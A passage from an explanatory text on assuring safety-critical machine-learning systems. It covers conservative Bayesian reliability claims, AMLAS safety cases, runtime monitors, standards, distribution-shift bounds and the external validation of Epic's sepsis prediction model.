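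Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject almost twenty years later and found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more testing, but the doubt then shifted to whether the simulator and the program that scores the answers were correct. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station needed a failure probability of 1 in 10 million demands, and that of a proposed newer British reactor needed 1 in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected the common misreading that they had set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on the failure probability anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. If they rewrote the original paper, they would put more emphasis on how much confidence the evidence justifies in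 each claim.

### Combining a partial belief with test results

Bayesian statistics can express that confidence. Before the test, the assessor states how probable she considers each possible failure rate, which is called her prior. She then uses Bayes' theorem to update these probabilities with the test results. This gives the probability that this particular detector meets its requirement, which a classical confidence level does not provide.

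But an assessor can seldom defend a complete prior. Her evidence may justify 80 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but not any particular way of spreading that confidence over the rates below it. When a test produces few failures or none, the conclusion can depend heavily on this choice. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) therefore examines what an expert can claim from a simple, partial belief, and other researchers have since developed the idea into conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what she can defend, then draws the least favourable conclusion that any prior consistent with her statement would give.

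Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended the method to tests in which some failures occur. Let *X* be the unknown failure rate and *ε* the developers' target. The assessor has prior confidence *θ* that *X* is at most *ε*, and is certain that *X* is at least some very small value *p*ₗ. She wants to claim that *X* is at most *p*, a limit less strict than the target. Theorem 1 in their paper states that after *k* failures in *n* independent cases, the lowest probability of this claim that is consistent with her beliefs is

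*θ* *x*₁ᵏ(1 − *x*₁)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / [*θ* *x*₁ᵏ(1 − *x*₁)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + (1 − *θ*) *x*₃ᵏ(1 − *x*₃)ⁿ⁻ᵏ].

Here *x*₁ is a rate between *p*ₗ and *ε*, and *x*₃ is a rate too high for the claim to be true, or right at its limit. The method chooses *x*₁ so that an acceptable detector would be as unlikely as possible to produce the observed results, and *x*₃ so that an unacceptable one would be as likely as possible to produce them. If the test shows no failures, *x*₁ equals the target *ε* and *x*₃ equals the limit *p*, so the formula becomes

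*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

For the pedestrian detector, suppose the target is 1 in 10,000, the claim is 1 in 1,000, and the assessor wants to be 95 per cent sure of the claim. Setting the formula equal to 0.95 and solving for *n* gives the number of failure-free encounters she needs. The last column shows how confident she could be after only 830.

| Prior confidence in the target | Failure-free encounters needed | Confidence in the claim after 830 |
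|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5,710 | 19% |
| 0.50 | 3,270 | 68% |
| 0.90 | 830 | 95% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 98% |

The classical test requires 2,995 encounters regardless of what the assessor believes. If she starts with a confidence of 0.5 that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, she needs slightly more, but she learns how probable it is that the detector is good enough. With a confidence of 0.9 she needs less than a third as many. With 0.95 she doesn't need the test, because anyone 95 per cent sure that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 must be at least as sure that it is below 1 in 1,000.

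A single failure raises the total number of encounters the assessor needs from 830 to about 7,000, if she assumes that no detector can fail less often than 2 times in a million. The method also never supports a claim stricter than the target. Even after a million encounters without a failure, she couldn't claim a rate of 1 in 20,000, because her stated beliefs don't distinguish between detectors with failure rates below 1 in 10,000.

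The same paper extends the method to new versions of a system, which matters for learned models because retraining can change all of their behaviour. Suppose the detector completes 830 encounters without a failure and its developers then retrain it. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the earlier result carries over in full. If she is 99 per cent sure, the formula requires about 240 more failure-free encounters with the new version. If she is 80 per cent sure, it requires about 2,190, far more than the original test. Further success with the old version cannot remove her doubt about the new one, because the old version could be excellent and the new one not.

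### What could justify a prior confidence of 0.9?

The 0.9 saves the manufacturer 2,440 encounters compared with 0.5, so it needs evidence of its own. Experience with earlier products is an obvious source. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses. If the assessor starts with no opinion about the method, the probability that it succeeds next time is

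(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

To reach 0.9, she needs eight earlier detectors that all met the target of 1 in 10,000. The classical method takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure to confirm that one detector meets the target, so confirming all eight takes about 240,000. She would save 2,440 encounters by relying on about a hundred times as many past ones. A company with a large fleet may have such records, but one making its first product does not.

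The earlier detectors must also resemble the new one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure the similarity of two pieces of software or of the processes that produced them. With learned models, it is unclear whether the same network trained on recordings from another country counts as the same kind of product. The US National Academies also warn in a report that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software.

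Zhao and colleagues consider a simpler part of the vehicle, a safety subsystem that only brings the car to a safe stop. This subsystem may not need machine learning, so engineers can write a complete specification for it and verify it by conventional methods. They can then ask how many similar subsystems, verified in the same way, proved free of dangerous faults after long use, and reduce that figure somewhat in case the records are incomplete. This could justify high prior confidence in the car, but it does not change the assessor's opinion of the detector.

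Sometimes the assessor has to ask experts for a probability. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) recommends structured interviews of the kind used in nuclear risk assessment, in which experts examine the evidence and explain their probabilities. Such interviews make a judgement easier to audit, but two careful experts may still give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. The assessor should then calculate the result for both figures. After 830 encounters, she would report that her confidence in the claim is between 68 and 95 per cent and that the test is inconclusive.

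She must also avoid counting evidence twice. If her 0.9 rests partly on the detector's good results on certain recordings, she cannot use those recordings again as the 830 test encounters.

A prior confidence of 0.9 is therefore plausible for a familiar product with a long record, or for a car with a simple, well-verified backup, but even 0.5 seems generous for a new neural network on its own.

### Records that omit the type of failure

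Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the method's conclusions are cautious only relative to the chosen claim, the statistical model and the stated beliefs, although its name suggests that they are always cautious. If any of these three changes, the least favourable prior changes too.

Their 2026 paper gives an example in which the assessor knows too little about the failures. A safety monitor in a self-driving car allows or overrides the car's planned movements. It can fail by overriding a safe plan or by allowing a dangerous one. Some records show which of these errors occurred, while others show only that the monitor failed.

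The difference does not matter as long as the monitor never fails, because all four versions of Salako and Muhammad's calculation then require the same number of cases. After one failure, the required numbers differ. In their example, the assessor starts with 90 per cent confidence that the monitor meets an extremely strict target of about 1 failure in 10 billion decisions. An assessor who knows only that a failure occurred can always regain 95 per cent confidence with enough further successes, but one who also knows the type of failure may never regain it.

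Suppose the monitor allowed a dangerous plan. The assessor believes that a good monitor makes some errors, but she has no evidence that it makes both types. Her beliefs are therefore consistent with every good monitor erring only by overriding safe plans. If that is so, the single dangerous error proves that this monitor is not a good one, and no number of later successes can change that. When the record omits the type of failure, the calculation leaves out this possibility because it treats the error as one that any good monitor might make.

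She can fix the calculation with evidence that each type of error has some minimum rate, even in the best systems. Salako and Muhammad suggest taking this evidence from published evaluations of similar detectors, which have repeatedly found remaining errors. Recovery becomes possible with a minimum rate of one in a million billion for each type. In the most extreme case they plot, however, it takes about 10 trillion further successes, a thousand times more than when the calculation doesn't separate errors by type.

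The effect is milder at the scale of the pedestrian detector. Suppose the limit of 1 in 1,000 covers misses and false alarms together, with a target of 1 in 10,000, a prior confidence of 0.9, and a minimum rate of one in a million for each type of error. After one failure of unknown type, the assessor needs about 7,000 encounters in total. If she knows the failure was a miss, she needs about 8,500. Without the separate minimum rates, she could never recover her confidence. Test records should therefore state what kind of failure occurred. If they do not, Salako and Muhammad advise calculating the result for every possible combination of types and reporting the lowest.

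Engineers may have trouble establishing whether a monitor's override was needed. If the monitor overrides a plan and the car brakes, nobody can observe whether the original plan would have ended in a collision. Engineers have to reconstruct that from recordings or a simulation, and the reconstruction may be wrong.

The assumption that test cases are independent needs similar care. In another calculation, Salako and Muhammad assume the assessor slightly doubts it. As successes accumulate, her guaranteed confidence first rises and then falls towards zero, because an extremely long run without failures could mean that conditions stayed easy.

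### How AMLAS builds the argument

Conservative Bayesian inference combines evidence about one number, but a safety case also has to explain why that number matters and whether the evidence behind it is sound. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a widely known method, developed at the University of York, for building a safety case for a learned component. The method has six stages, which run alongside development. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a template argument with its own claims and evidence, and the completed templates together form the component's safety case.

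In the scoping stage, the team states which of the vehicle's safety requirements the component must help meet, and in which environment. For example, the pedestrian detector must recognise people at a crossing from 50 metres away. The team does not yet specify anything about neural networks. It may demand less of the learned component if a conventional one backs it up. If the backup is a person, the team must consider how people behave in that role, including their tendency to trust an automatic system too much. The argument assumes that the vehicle-level requirements are right, which a separate safety case for the whole vehicle has to show.

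Under AMLAS, the team translates the safety requirement into properties that it can measure in a model. AMLAS always asks for requirements on performance, such as locating a person to within five pixels, and on robustness, such as recognising people in any pose. The requirements must also reflect how dangerous each error is, since reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than reading it as 30. Experts then review the requirements, or the team simulates a component that only just meets them and checks whether the vehicle stays safe. Without this step, a test could confirm that a component meets one of the guidance's example requirements, identifying people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, but not that the car will stop in time.

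The team also writes requirements for the data, which must be relevant to the place of use, cover its variations, be accurately labelled and have a suitable balance. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the need for balance with a model for predicting acute kidney failure, which had impressive reported accuracy but was trained on data from a group of patients that was 93.6 per cent male. To illustrate coverage, they combine 43 types of road sign with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of concealment, which gives 16,856 combinations. Few teams can collect data for every combination, so most have to identify the gaps and argue why each is acceptable. For example, nobody can responsibly film young children running in front of fast cars, but the safety case still has to address that situation.

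In the learning stage, developers train several candidate models and compare them on internal test data. They log their decisions, including the settings they tried and how they traded off misses against false alarms. If a candidate does badly in bright sunlight, they may collect more images taken in those conditions. The internal test results help the team choose a model, but they are weaker evidence for the safety case because developers see them repeatedly.

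Verification then tests the chosen model on data that its developers have not seen. The template divides the claim that the model is safe enough into one claim for each performance and robustness requirement, and test results support each of these claims. Other branches of the argument justify the requirements, the data and the training process. If the experts reviewed the requirements only superficially, a perfect test result does not strengthen the branch that justifies them.

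During deployment, the team installs the model on the intended hardware and tests it there. Some requirements, such as limits on response time, only make sense at this point because response time depends on the chip in the car.

AMLAS asks the people who collect the verification data to test the model "to breaking point" and to concentrate on difficult conditions within the operating domain. This data is meant for finding failures, and it over-represents difficult conditions. A team that wants to claim a failure rate must therefore also use a random sample or correct for the over-representation.

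### What monitors and system design add

A safety case can also rely on what the vehicle does when the learned component fails. Salako and Muhammad describe a common arrangement in which one channel plans the car's movement and a second checks the plan. If the plan fails the check, the car switches to a simple fallback such as a controlled stop. The monitor that rejected unfamiliar images in Sahu and Carlan's stop-sign experiment could be part of the checking channel.

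A monitor adds claims that need their own evidence. The team has to measure how often the monitor accepts an image on which the detector fails, and how often it causes unnecessary stops. The team also has to show that the fallback is safe wherever the car may use it, since stopping in the middle of a tunnel may create a new danger. If the monitor is a neural network, validating it involves the same difficulties as validating the detector.

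Splitting a requirement between components seems to save a lot of testing. In the earlier example, engineers split the car's limit of 1 failure in 100,000 encounters into 1 in 1,000 for the detector and 1 in 100 for the radar-triggered emergency brake. Showing that the whole car meets its limit takes about 300,000 encounters without a failure. Testing the parts separately takes 2,995 for the detector and 299 for the brake. However, the chance that at least one of the two bounds is wrong can be as high as 10 per cent.

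The saving mostly disappears if engineers wait for the 299 encounters to occur on the road. The detector must have missed each one, and a detector that just meets its limit misses one in every 1,000. The engineers therefore need about 299,000 encounters, almost as many as for the whole car. Butler and Finelli found the same problem with separate versions of a program, because what matters is how often both parts fail together.

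Engineers can instead switch the detector off on a test track and let dummies cross in front of the car. They need far fewer encounters this way, but they have to argue that the brake works as well in situations where the camera fails as it does on the track. They can support this argument with what they know about the sensors. The brake's radar does not need light, so darkness that hides a pedestrian from the camera should not affect the brake. Heavy rain may impair both sensors, so the team should also test the brake in heavy rain or keep the car out of it. The team can use such arguments about the design to reduce the number of tests and work out which ones it still needs.

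### How much weight standards give to tests

Standards differ in how they use test results. The guidance for aircraft software that Littlewood and Strigini examined in 1993 set no numerical limit on software errors, because its drafters did not trust the available methods of estimating them. It relied instead on good development practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini considered this inconsistent, since the aircraft's risk analysis still required the software to have a very low probability of failure.

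IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, gives statistical tests a larger role. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating systems at its strictest safety level, although it also states that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. The standard also prescribes stricter development practices for more critical software. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini call it astonishing that the standard's users still disagree about what reliability they can claim on the basis of following those practices.

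For road vehicles, Salako and Muhammad describe a group of standards that build on one another. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur without any fault, for example when a detector works as designed but does not recognise someone in an unusual costume. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adapts both to components that use artificial intelligence and gives guidance on building convincing safety claims about them. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, provides a structure for examining the evidence behind such claims.

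ISO/PAS 8800 mainly helps a manufacturer build its safety argument, while UL 4600 is more useful to someone who has to scrutinise it. Both link evidence to claims, so the value of a test depends on what the manufacturer wants to conclude from it.

### Can a safety case justify a decision already made?

The manufacturer usually writes its own safety case, often after it has paid for the development and announced the product. Critics can object that a determined manufacturer will always find an argument that its product is safe. If the detector does badly in rain, the manufacturer can point to the emergency brake, and if it has little data on the brake, it can point to the quality of its development process. It can hardly explain away a measured failure rate above a limit set in advance, but an argument with dozens of claims offers many ways to compensate for a bad result.

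The objection also applies to conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose a company starts with a prior of 0.5 and runs out of money after 830 encounters without a failure. It has 68 per cent confidence in its claim, which is not enough to pass, but it would pass if it then changed the prior to 0.9. The method finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with a stated belief, but it does not test whether that belief is reasonable.

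Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that some people had cited their argument about the limits of testing to defend the existing rules for aircraft software. These people reasoned that if nobody can demonstrate a rate of one failure per billion hours, regulators were right to certify aircraft without such a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini concluded instead that if the evidence supports only limited confidence, regulators should either not allow the system or openly accept a higher risk.

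Defenders of safety cases can reply that a decision based on test results alone also depends on an argument, but an unwritten one. Anyone who approves the detector because of its score assumes that the labels are right, the recordings match the roads the car will drive on, and the car brakes in time. A written case lets readers see and dispute these assumptions. AMLAS, for instance, requires the team to record its data choices and justify every gap.

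The reply is convincing only if the reader is independent, has access to the evidence and can refuse approval. Several of the safeguards for a fair test also work here. The team can settle its claims and its prior confidence before the final test, and let outsiders choose the verification data. Salako and Muhammad also mention Assurance 2.0, an approach to safety cases that explicitly deals with defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. One defeater for the pedestrian case is that heavy rain may disable the camera and the radar together. If the team can neither rule this out nor keep the car out of heavy rain, the claim about the emergency brake fails, however many encounters the detector has passed.

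## Do test results hold when conditions differ from the test?

A safety case for the pedestrian detector usually assumes that the test recordings resemble the roads where the car will drive. When the situations met in use differ from those tested, researchers call the difference a distribution shift. If familiar situations only become more or less common, testers can correct the old result by calculation. If the situations are new, or the right answer has changed, they need new data.

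### When familiar situations change in frequency

Suppose a detector fails in 0.1 per cent of encounters by day and 2 per cent at night. In a test where 5 per cent of encounters happen at night, its failure rate is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%.

A taxi company then runs the car mostly in the evening, so that 40 per cent of encounters happen at night:

0.60 × 0.1% + 0.40 × 2% = 0.86%.

The same detector now fails more than four times as often. Testers can predict this from the old test by giving each case a weight, as in the example of the two towns. In general, the weight is the probability *q*(*x*) of meeting case *x* in use divided by its probability *p*(*x*) in the test. If *e*(*x*) is 1 when the system fails and 0 when it does not, then

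estimated failure rate in use = (1/*n*) Σ (*q*(*xᵢ*) / *p*(*xᵢ*)) *e*(*xᵢ*).

Here each night case has a weight of 0.40/0.05 = 8 and each day case a weight of 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. These weights raise the estimate from 0.195 to 0.86 per cent. As with the two towns, the correction reduces precision. The corrected figure from a test of 10,000 encounters is only about as precise as one from 1,350 encounters drawn in the new proportions.

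Mohri's New York University lecture slides, *Advanced Machine Learning*, give two conditions for correcting a biased sample. Every case that can occur in use must also have been possible in the test, since otherwise *p*(*x*) is zero and the weight is undefined. The right answer for any input must also be the same in the test and in use. In practice, testers also need accurate weights, as the earlier example of rainy nights showed.

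The categories must also be narrow enough to separate conditions with different failure rates. If the taxis work in a district without street lights, where the detector misses 5 per cent of people at night, the true failure rate is 2.06 per cent. The weighted estimate is still 0.86 per cent because the night tests covered only lit streets.

### When the situations or the right answers are new

Statisticians distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in the right answers. In *Lecture 2*, Tian (2024) calls the first covariate shift and the second posterior drift. The unlit district is a covariate shift that weighting cannot correct, because the test contained no unlit streets. Posterior drift would occur if the manufacturer decided that people on electric scooters count as pedestrians. The images would look the same, but some of the old labels would be wrong.

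Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on how much worse a model can do in a new place. Let *ε*ₛ(*h*) be the error rate of model *h* in the source, where developers trained and tested it, and *ε*ₜ(*h*) its error rate in the target, where people will use it. For a model that sorts inputs into two classes,

*ε*ₜ(*h*) ≤ *ε*ₛ(*h*) + ½*d* + *λ*.

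The term *d* measures how much the source and target differ, relative to the family of models that *h* comes from. Any two models in the family disagree at some rate in the source and at some rate in the target. The largest difference between these two rates, over all pairs, is ½*d*. The term *λ* is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single model in the family can achieve.

To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the model that achieves *λ*. In the target, the error of *h* is at most the error of *h*\* plus the rate at which the two models disagree. That rate is at most ½*d* higher in the target than in the source. In the source, the rate is at most the sum of the two models' errors there. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

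Testers can measure *ε*ₛ(*h*) with labelled test data, and estimate *d* by training a classifier to tell unlabelled images from the two places apart. The better the classifier does, the larger *d* is. But *λ* includes the error of *h*\* in the target, which nobody can measure without labelled target data. A team with enough such data can measure the detector's error there directly and does not need the bound.

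The unmeasurable term, *λ*, can account for all of a model's error in a new setting. Two hospitals could have identical patients but define a disease differently, so that their labels disagree for 10 per cent of patients. The inputs are the same, so *d* is zero. A model that makes no errors in the first hospital will be wrong about 10 per cent of patients in the second, and *λ* is at least 10 per cent. No amount of unlabelled data from the second hospital would reveal this.

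Even the measurable terms are too coarse for strict requirements. ½*d* is below 1 in 1,000 only if the best classifier for telling the two places apart is wrong on about 49.95 per cent of images from each, when guessing would be wrong on 50 per cent. The full theorem adds an allowance for estimating *d* from a sample. With a million unlabelled images from each place and a family of models far simpler than any neural network (a VC dimension of 10), this allowance alone is about 7 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The bound therefore shows what has to be true for a result to carry over, but it cannot support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000.

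### Evidence that accuracy carries over

The bound describes the worst case, and experimental results are often much better. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on data like its training data and on data that differed in some way. They plotted the two accuracies against each other and measured how closely the models followed a straight line. An *R*² of 1 means the line perfectly predicts accuracy on the differing data, and 0 means it does not help predict it.

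| Difference between the two test sets | Models | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and a later collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 and the same pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 and from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models pretrained on other images | 66 | 0.881 |
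| Wildlife cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite and wildlife data come from WILDS, a collection of data sets with shifts in conditions that occur in real applications. On most of these data sets, a model that did better on the ordinary test also did better under the new conditions, whatever its architecture, size or length of training.

A close fit does not mean that accuracy stays the same. The models follow a line only after a transformation, Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted this line for the foggy pictures:

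Φ⁻¹(accuracy in fog) = 0.834 × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) − 0.228.

A model that is 95 per cent accurate on ordinary pictures would be about 87.4 per cent accurate on foggy ones, so its error rate would rise from 5 to about 12.6 per cent.

Miller and colleagues explain such lines with a simplified theory. Each class is a round cloud of points, and the shift moves the clouds, changes their spread, or both, in a way that doesn't depend on the model. The shift then multiplies the transformed accuracy by an almost constant factor, which is 0.7 in their illustration. With that factor, a model that fails once in 1,000 cases before the shift would fail about once in 65 after it, so a shift can affect accuracy in a very regular way and still be disastrous for safety.

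The theory also predicts that the line should disappear when the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Miller and colleagues checked this by adding two kinds of random noise to pictures. Noise with the same statistical structure as the pictures gave an *R*² of 0.93, but noise that affected every pixel independently gave only 0.44.

To use the line for a new town, a manufacturer has to know the line's slope and position, which normally requires labelled data from that town. Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line for neural networks without those labels. They counted how often pairs of networks gave the same answer, and found that when accuracy followed a line, agreement followed nearly the same one. For the foggy pictures, the agreement line gives an accuracy of about 88.3 per cent for the 95 per cent model, less than one percentage point from the figure above.

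On data sets where agreement followed a line, Baek and colleagues' method predicted accuracy with an average error of 2 percentage points or less. Where accuracy did not follow a line, agreement did not either, so testers can check for this before relying on the prediction. But an error of 2 percentage points is twenty times the pedestrian detector's maximum allowed failure rate. The method can help a team decide which town to examine first, but it cannot show that the detector meets its requirement there. Baek and colleagues also note that no method can work for every shift without assumptions.

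### Equal test scores and different behaviour

Camelyon17, one of the WILDS data sets, shows how poorly accuracy under familiar conditions can predict accuracy under new ones. The task is to say whether a small patch of breast tissue contains a tumour. Models learn from some hospitals' images and are tested on images from another hospital, which stains and scans its samples differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95 per cent accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent at the new one. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove this variation. Altering the training images to make them more varied reduced it but did not remove it.

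D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently under other conditions. Which of these models it produces may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start training. A developer who looks only at test scores cannot tell which model will work under those other conditions.

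A model that fails when conditions change may even score higher on the test than one that holds up. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates objects whose class depends on their shape, while their colour only tends to match the class. When colour matched in 98 per cent of training cases, an ordinary model relied on colour and was about 99 per cent accurate. When the experimenters reversed the relation between colour and class, its accuracy fell to 14 per cent. A model restricted to shape stayed near 85 per cent throughout. On test data like the training data, the colour model would therefore score about 14 percentage points higher. Real shifts are seldom this extreme, but the cancer models that read the scanner's identification number relied on the same kind of shortcut.

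Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that Miller and colleagues found so many straight lines because most popular test collections do not contain the shifts that make shortcuts harmful. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cows by the green pasture behind them. If the cows in the second test set also stand on grass, that test is too similar to the first to expose the shortcut. The models that use the shortcut best then get the highest scores on both sets, which produces the straight line.

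Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used test sets for groups of images on which the relation does not hold, and found groups of images with similar content. The similarity matters because a search through enough subsets would turn up some exceptions by chance. It lets a team check whether the same kind of image causes trouble in new data, which the team could not do with an arbitrary list of exceptions.

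*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to make accuracy in new conditions fall as ordinary accuracy rises. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that current methods for estimating accuracy without labels fail when groups within the data contain strong shortcuts. On a data set without that problem, the agreement method ranked models fairly well, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.92 in the seven categories tested.

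The 2021 measurements are still valid, but they no longer justify a general expectation that models with better test scores will perform better elsewhere. The relation holds when the shortcuts a model has learned still work under the new conditions. Someone who knows the application has to judge whether they will still work in a new town or hospital, and then test that judgement with labelled data.

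### The Epic sepsis model at its developer and in hospitals

In medicine, testing a model on patients from a place that played no part in its development is called external validation. One of the best-known examples concerns sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs and is easier to treat when doctors recognise it early. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, offered a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals used it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

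Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system.

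Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent of the total. It identified 843 of the patients with sepsis and missed the other 1,709, or 67 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the alerts were correct, so staff had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it identified, or 7 per cent of all those with sepsis, had not received timely antibiotics from clinicians.

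According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning that hospitals must do before using the model. Epic also said that the hospital's low threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would cause fewer false alarms. But the threshold was within the range Epic recommended, and a higher one would have missed more patients. Changing it would not have affected the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. Epic's point about tuning is stronger, since a model fitted to one hospital's records may need adjusting for another's.

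Different definitions of sepsis also explain part of the gap. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The researchers used a definition closer to that of American public health authorities and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of little clinical value. A model can score well by predicting what doctors have already noticed and still be of little help to them. Weighting could not have corrected for this difference, because the two evaluations labelled cases differently.

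The Epic sepsis model's performance also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reviews external validations in which the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

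### What newer validations of the sepsis model show

The 2021 figures describe a version that Epic has since replaced, although more than 100 organisations still used it in August 2025. Version 2, released in 2022, is a different type of model, and hospitals can train it further on their own records. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned it first. For each system, the table gives the threshold at which the model would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, and the share of patients flagged at that threshold who had sepsis.

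| Health system | AUROC | Threshold for catching 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the hospitals' results roughly matched or exceeded the developer's. Version 1, running in the background at the same four systems, scored 0.65 to 0.84. The study does not show how much of the improvement came from local tuning, because no site ran version 2 without it.

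An AUROC does not show whether a threshold chosen at one hospital will work at another. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35 instead of 14, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its sepsis cases. The results also exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

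Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested how the definition of sepsis alone affects a model's measured performance. They ran one locally trained copy of version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, and evaluated it against three established definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 with the definition used for reporting hospital quality, 0.89 with the one used in most clinical research, and 0.85 with the one used for public health surveillance. The patients and the model's scores were the same each time, but the number of encounters that counted as sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832.

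They also checked whether the model was still recognising what clinicians already suspected. When they kept only the predictions made before anyone ordered a lactic acid test, a common step when doctors suspect sepsis, the AUROC for the research definition fell to 0.75. In a similar comparison at their four systems, Wong, Currey and colleagues found a much smaller drop, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The model may therefore still depend on clinicians' suspicions in some hospitals, and a hospital adopting it cannot tell from the published figures whether it will be one of them.

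### Testing at sites that developers have not used

The most direct evidence that a particular system works in new places comes from testing it in places that contributed nothing to its development. The developers of the pedestrian detector could train it on recordings from eight towns and test it in others. They could also leave out each of the eight towns in turn, train on the other seven and test on the one left out. That shows whether their training method tends to work in new places, but each round produces a different network, so someone still has to test the final version in a town outside the eight.

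Here the town is the unit that matters, since a million encounters in one town give little information about another. Suppose assessors draw *n* towns at random from all those where the car will operate, and the detector passes in every one. By the same calculation as for encounters, the upper 95 per cent limit on the share of towns where it would fail is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The limit is 53 per cent with four towns, 26 per cent with ten, and just under 5 per cent with 59. If the detector must complete 2,995 encounters without a miss in each town, 59 towns require about 177,000 encounters. Results that agree across four health systems are therefore weak evidence about the many others that use the same model, even with 227,091 patient encounters. The four in the sepsis study were also not a random sample, because researchers who work there chose them.

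Few manufacturers can afford to test in 59 towns, so they usually have to choose sites that differ in the ways most likely to matter, such as street lighting, climate and local dress. A failure at one site is very informative. If the detector passes at every site, the assessor has to argue that the next town resembles one already tested.

Testing is easier for a buyer who only needs to know how a model performs at one site, because the buyer can run it there without acting on its output. Mass General Brigham trained its copy of the sepsis model on patients from early 2023 and ran it from March to August 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. A taxi company could likewise install the detector in cars with human drivers, record its output, and have annotators label a random sample of encounters. Such a trial directly measures the failure rate at that site, including the effects of new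 situations, changed labels, and changed frequencies.

### Monitoring for shift in use

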